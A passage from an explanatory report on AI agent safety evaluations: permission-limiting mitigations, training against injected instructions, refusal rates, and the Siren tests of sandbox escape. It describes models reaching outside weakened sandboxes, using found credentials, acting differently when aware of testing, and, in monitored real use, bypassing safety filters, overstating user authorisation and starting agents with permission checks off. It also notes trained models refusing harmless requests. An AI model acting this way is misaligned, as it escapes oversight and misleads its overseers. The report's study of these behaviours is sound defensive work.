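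*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a successor for agents that operate a computer through its screen, has the same difficulty. Its planner plans the whole task in advance, including branches for what the screen might show. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who controls part of the screen may still be able to influence which branch the system takes.

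### What narrower tools cost

CODE-KIT, the mitigation in *SWE-Misbehavior*, narrows the agent's tools instead. A separate model reads the user's request and selects a few rules and specialised tools for it, such as one that can edit only a single function. *SWE-Misbehavior* compares CODE-KIT with four alternatives, including Progent, which enforces permissions while the agent runs. Both scaffolds used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives percentages of tasks.

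| Mitigation | Failed, smolagents | Failed, OpenHands | Environment changed, smolagents | Environment changed, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 40.1 | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| Rules in the prompt | 44.0 | 46.9 | 8.3 | 17.6 |
| All the specialised tools at once | 52.6 | 38.8 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Progent | 29.0 | 30.1 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| CODE-KIT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 |

Enforced permissions didn't reduce the number of tasks these agents finished, but rules in the prompt did, as did giving smolagents all the specialised tools at once. With so many tools to choose from, agents occasionally picked the wrong one. The failure rates are approximate because the judge was least reliable when assessing task completion. Do and colleagues also warn that Progent's figures for environment changes aren't directly comparable with the others, because Progent blocks actions during the run.

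CODE-KIT's headline result, a 52% drop in average misbehaviour with smolagents, overstates how well it restrains agents. Two of the 11 measures in the average, failing the task and not reading the right files, account for about half of the improvement in each scaffold. Unneeded changes to the environment became slightly more common in smolagents, and the share of tasks with unrequested deletions fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%.

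CODE-KIT also doesn't strictly limit the agent in OpenHands, where the agent keeps its ordinary file editor and command line and can use them to bypass the specialised tools. Do and colleagues conclude that permissions need to apply to every tool the agent has.

### Training on tool calls as well as chat

Training for agents uses a whole trajectory, including the tools, their output and every call the model made, whereas chat training uses a prompt and its replies. The reward therefore has to depend on what the agent did. Under the formula r = h × s, for instance, the safety score s would have to cover the tool calls. Otherwise, an agent could delete the wrong table and still earn a full reward for a polite summary.

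OpenAI used this kind of training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the model's system card (2025). The company had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they found changes made by the user. So during training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward for leaving them alone. On a test of preserving users' changes, the model scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex.

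Developers can also train a model to give some instructions priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI planted instructions in tool output and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. The training made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack, including some not in the training data, but the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

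OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) tried to avoid that side effect. In each task, a low-priority message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, and a simple program checks the answer, so the model can't earn the reward by refusing everything. After GPT-5 mini trained on these tasks, its average score for following the right instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of capability. Comparing the same model before and after the extra training gives much better evidence about training than comparing two product releases.

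### Refusals in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system cards report refusal rates for more than one kind of agent, and the rankings of models differ between them. In the September 2026 comparison of four models, Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in Claude Code. Anthropic also gave the same models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused the most of these, at 93.8%, while the others refused about 85%. A model's refusal rate as a coding agent is therefore a poor predictor of its refusal rate in other agent work.

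In the coding and computer-use tests, the newer Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often, according to its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its limits. Refusing a malicious user and staying within an honest user's limits therefore seem to be separate skills, and training can improve one while the other gets worse.

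Newer models aren't guaranteed to be better at staying within limits either. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, had done worse than its predecessor on a test of this.

### Tempting models out of a weakened sandbox

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested what Claude models do when isolation fails. They gave the models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, and something outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task.

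*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes a test with 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait was a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some requests stressed urgency or asked the agent to search for something, but none told or allowed it to leave the sandbox. A stronger outer sandbox protected real systems, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

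*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much, since it would be three or four scenarios out of 1,700.

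These figures appear to include any use of what the model found. Siren also has a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the model had no reasonable grounds for thinking the use was allowed. By that measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Most of the improvement is therefore in what they do afterwards. That improvement matters a great deal if the bait is a production credential, but if the sandbox is meant to keep data private, looking alone can do harm.

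A system prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report any missing permission reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%, leaving a rate of about 2% or less for the newest models. The general rules that Do and colleagues tested had no such effect, probably because they didn't specify the boundary. However, like the safety check in JAWS-Bench, the prompt describes the exact problem being tested. In a long session, it would also have to remain in context after compaction, perhaps through constraint pinning.

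Anthropic then combined the prompt with auto mode and a tool for reporting gaps in the sandbox. Unjustified use of outside resources fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. The company warns that these rates don't predict how often such behaviour occurs in real work, and that the measures are no substitute for fixing the sandbox.

### What the improvement says about training

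The drop from 39% to about 3% must come from a change in what newer models tend to do, at least during the test, rather than from an inability to escape. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic thinks that training on examples and practice environments about respecting limits may have helped the newer models do better, but it hasn't fully established the cause. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one part of their training.

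Comparing versions of a single model comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe unwanted actions of this kind came from earlier versions, before some of the company's most effective training. But people may have used the versions for different lengths of time and on different tasks. The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them with boundary examples, and run both through Siren.

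Even that experiment would have a problem if the models can tell they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, the audit's judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model chose to do. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

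The possible effect on Siren's results is easy to work out. Let f be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, a its rate of using outside resources in those, and b its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

m = f × a + (1 − f) × b.

If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, a would be 0. With m = 3.1% and f = 43%, b would then be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below 39%. But if the model recognised 95% of the scenarios, b could be as high as 62%. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, and a model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so the right value of f for Siren could be much higher or lower.

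The assumption that models behave better in tests may also be wrong. In the four incidents where Claude gained access to real systems, its instructions described a simulation. When AISI's scenario was replayed, Mythos 5 also often reasoned that its targets were simulated. A model that mistakes a weak sandbox for a puzzle might be more willing to leave it. Siren would then overstate the risk in real work.

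Records of real use avoid much of this problem. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. However, most responses in ordinary work offer no opportunity to cross a boundary, so this figure can't be compared with Siren's without knowing how many responses offered one.
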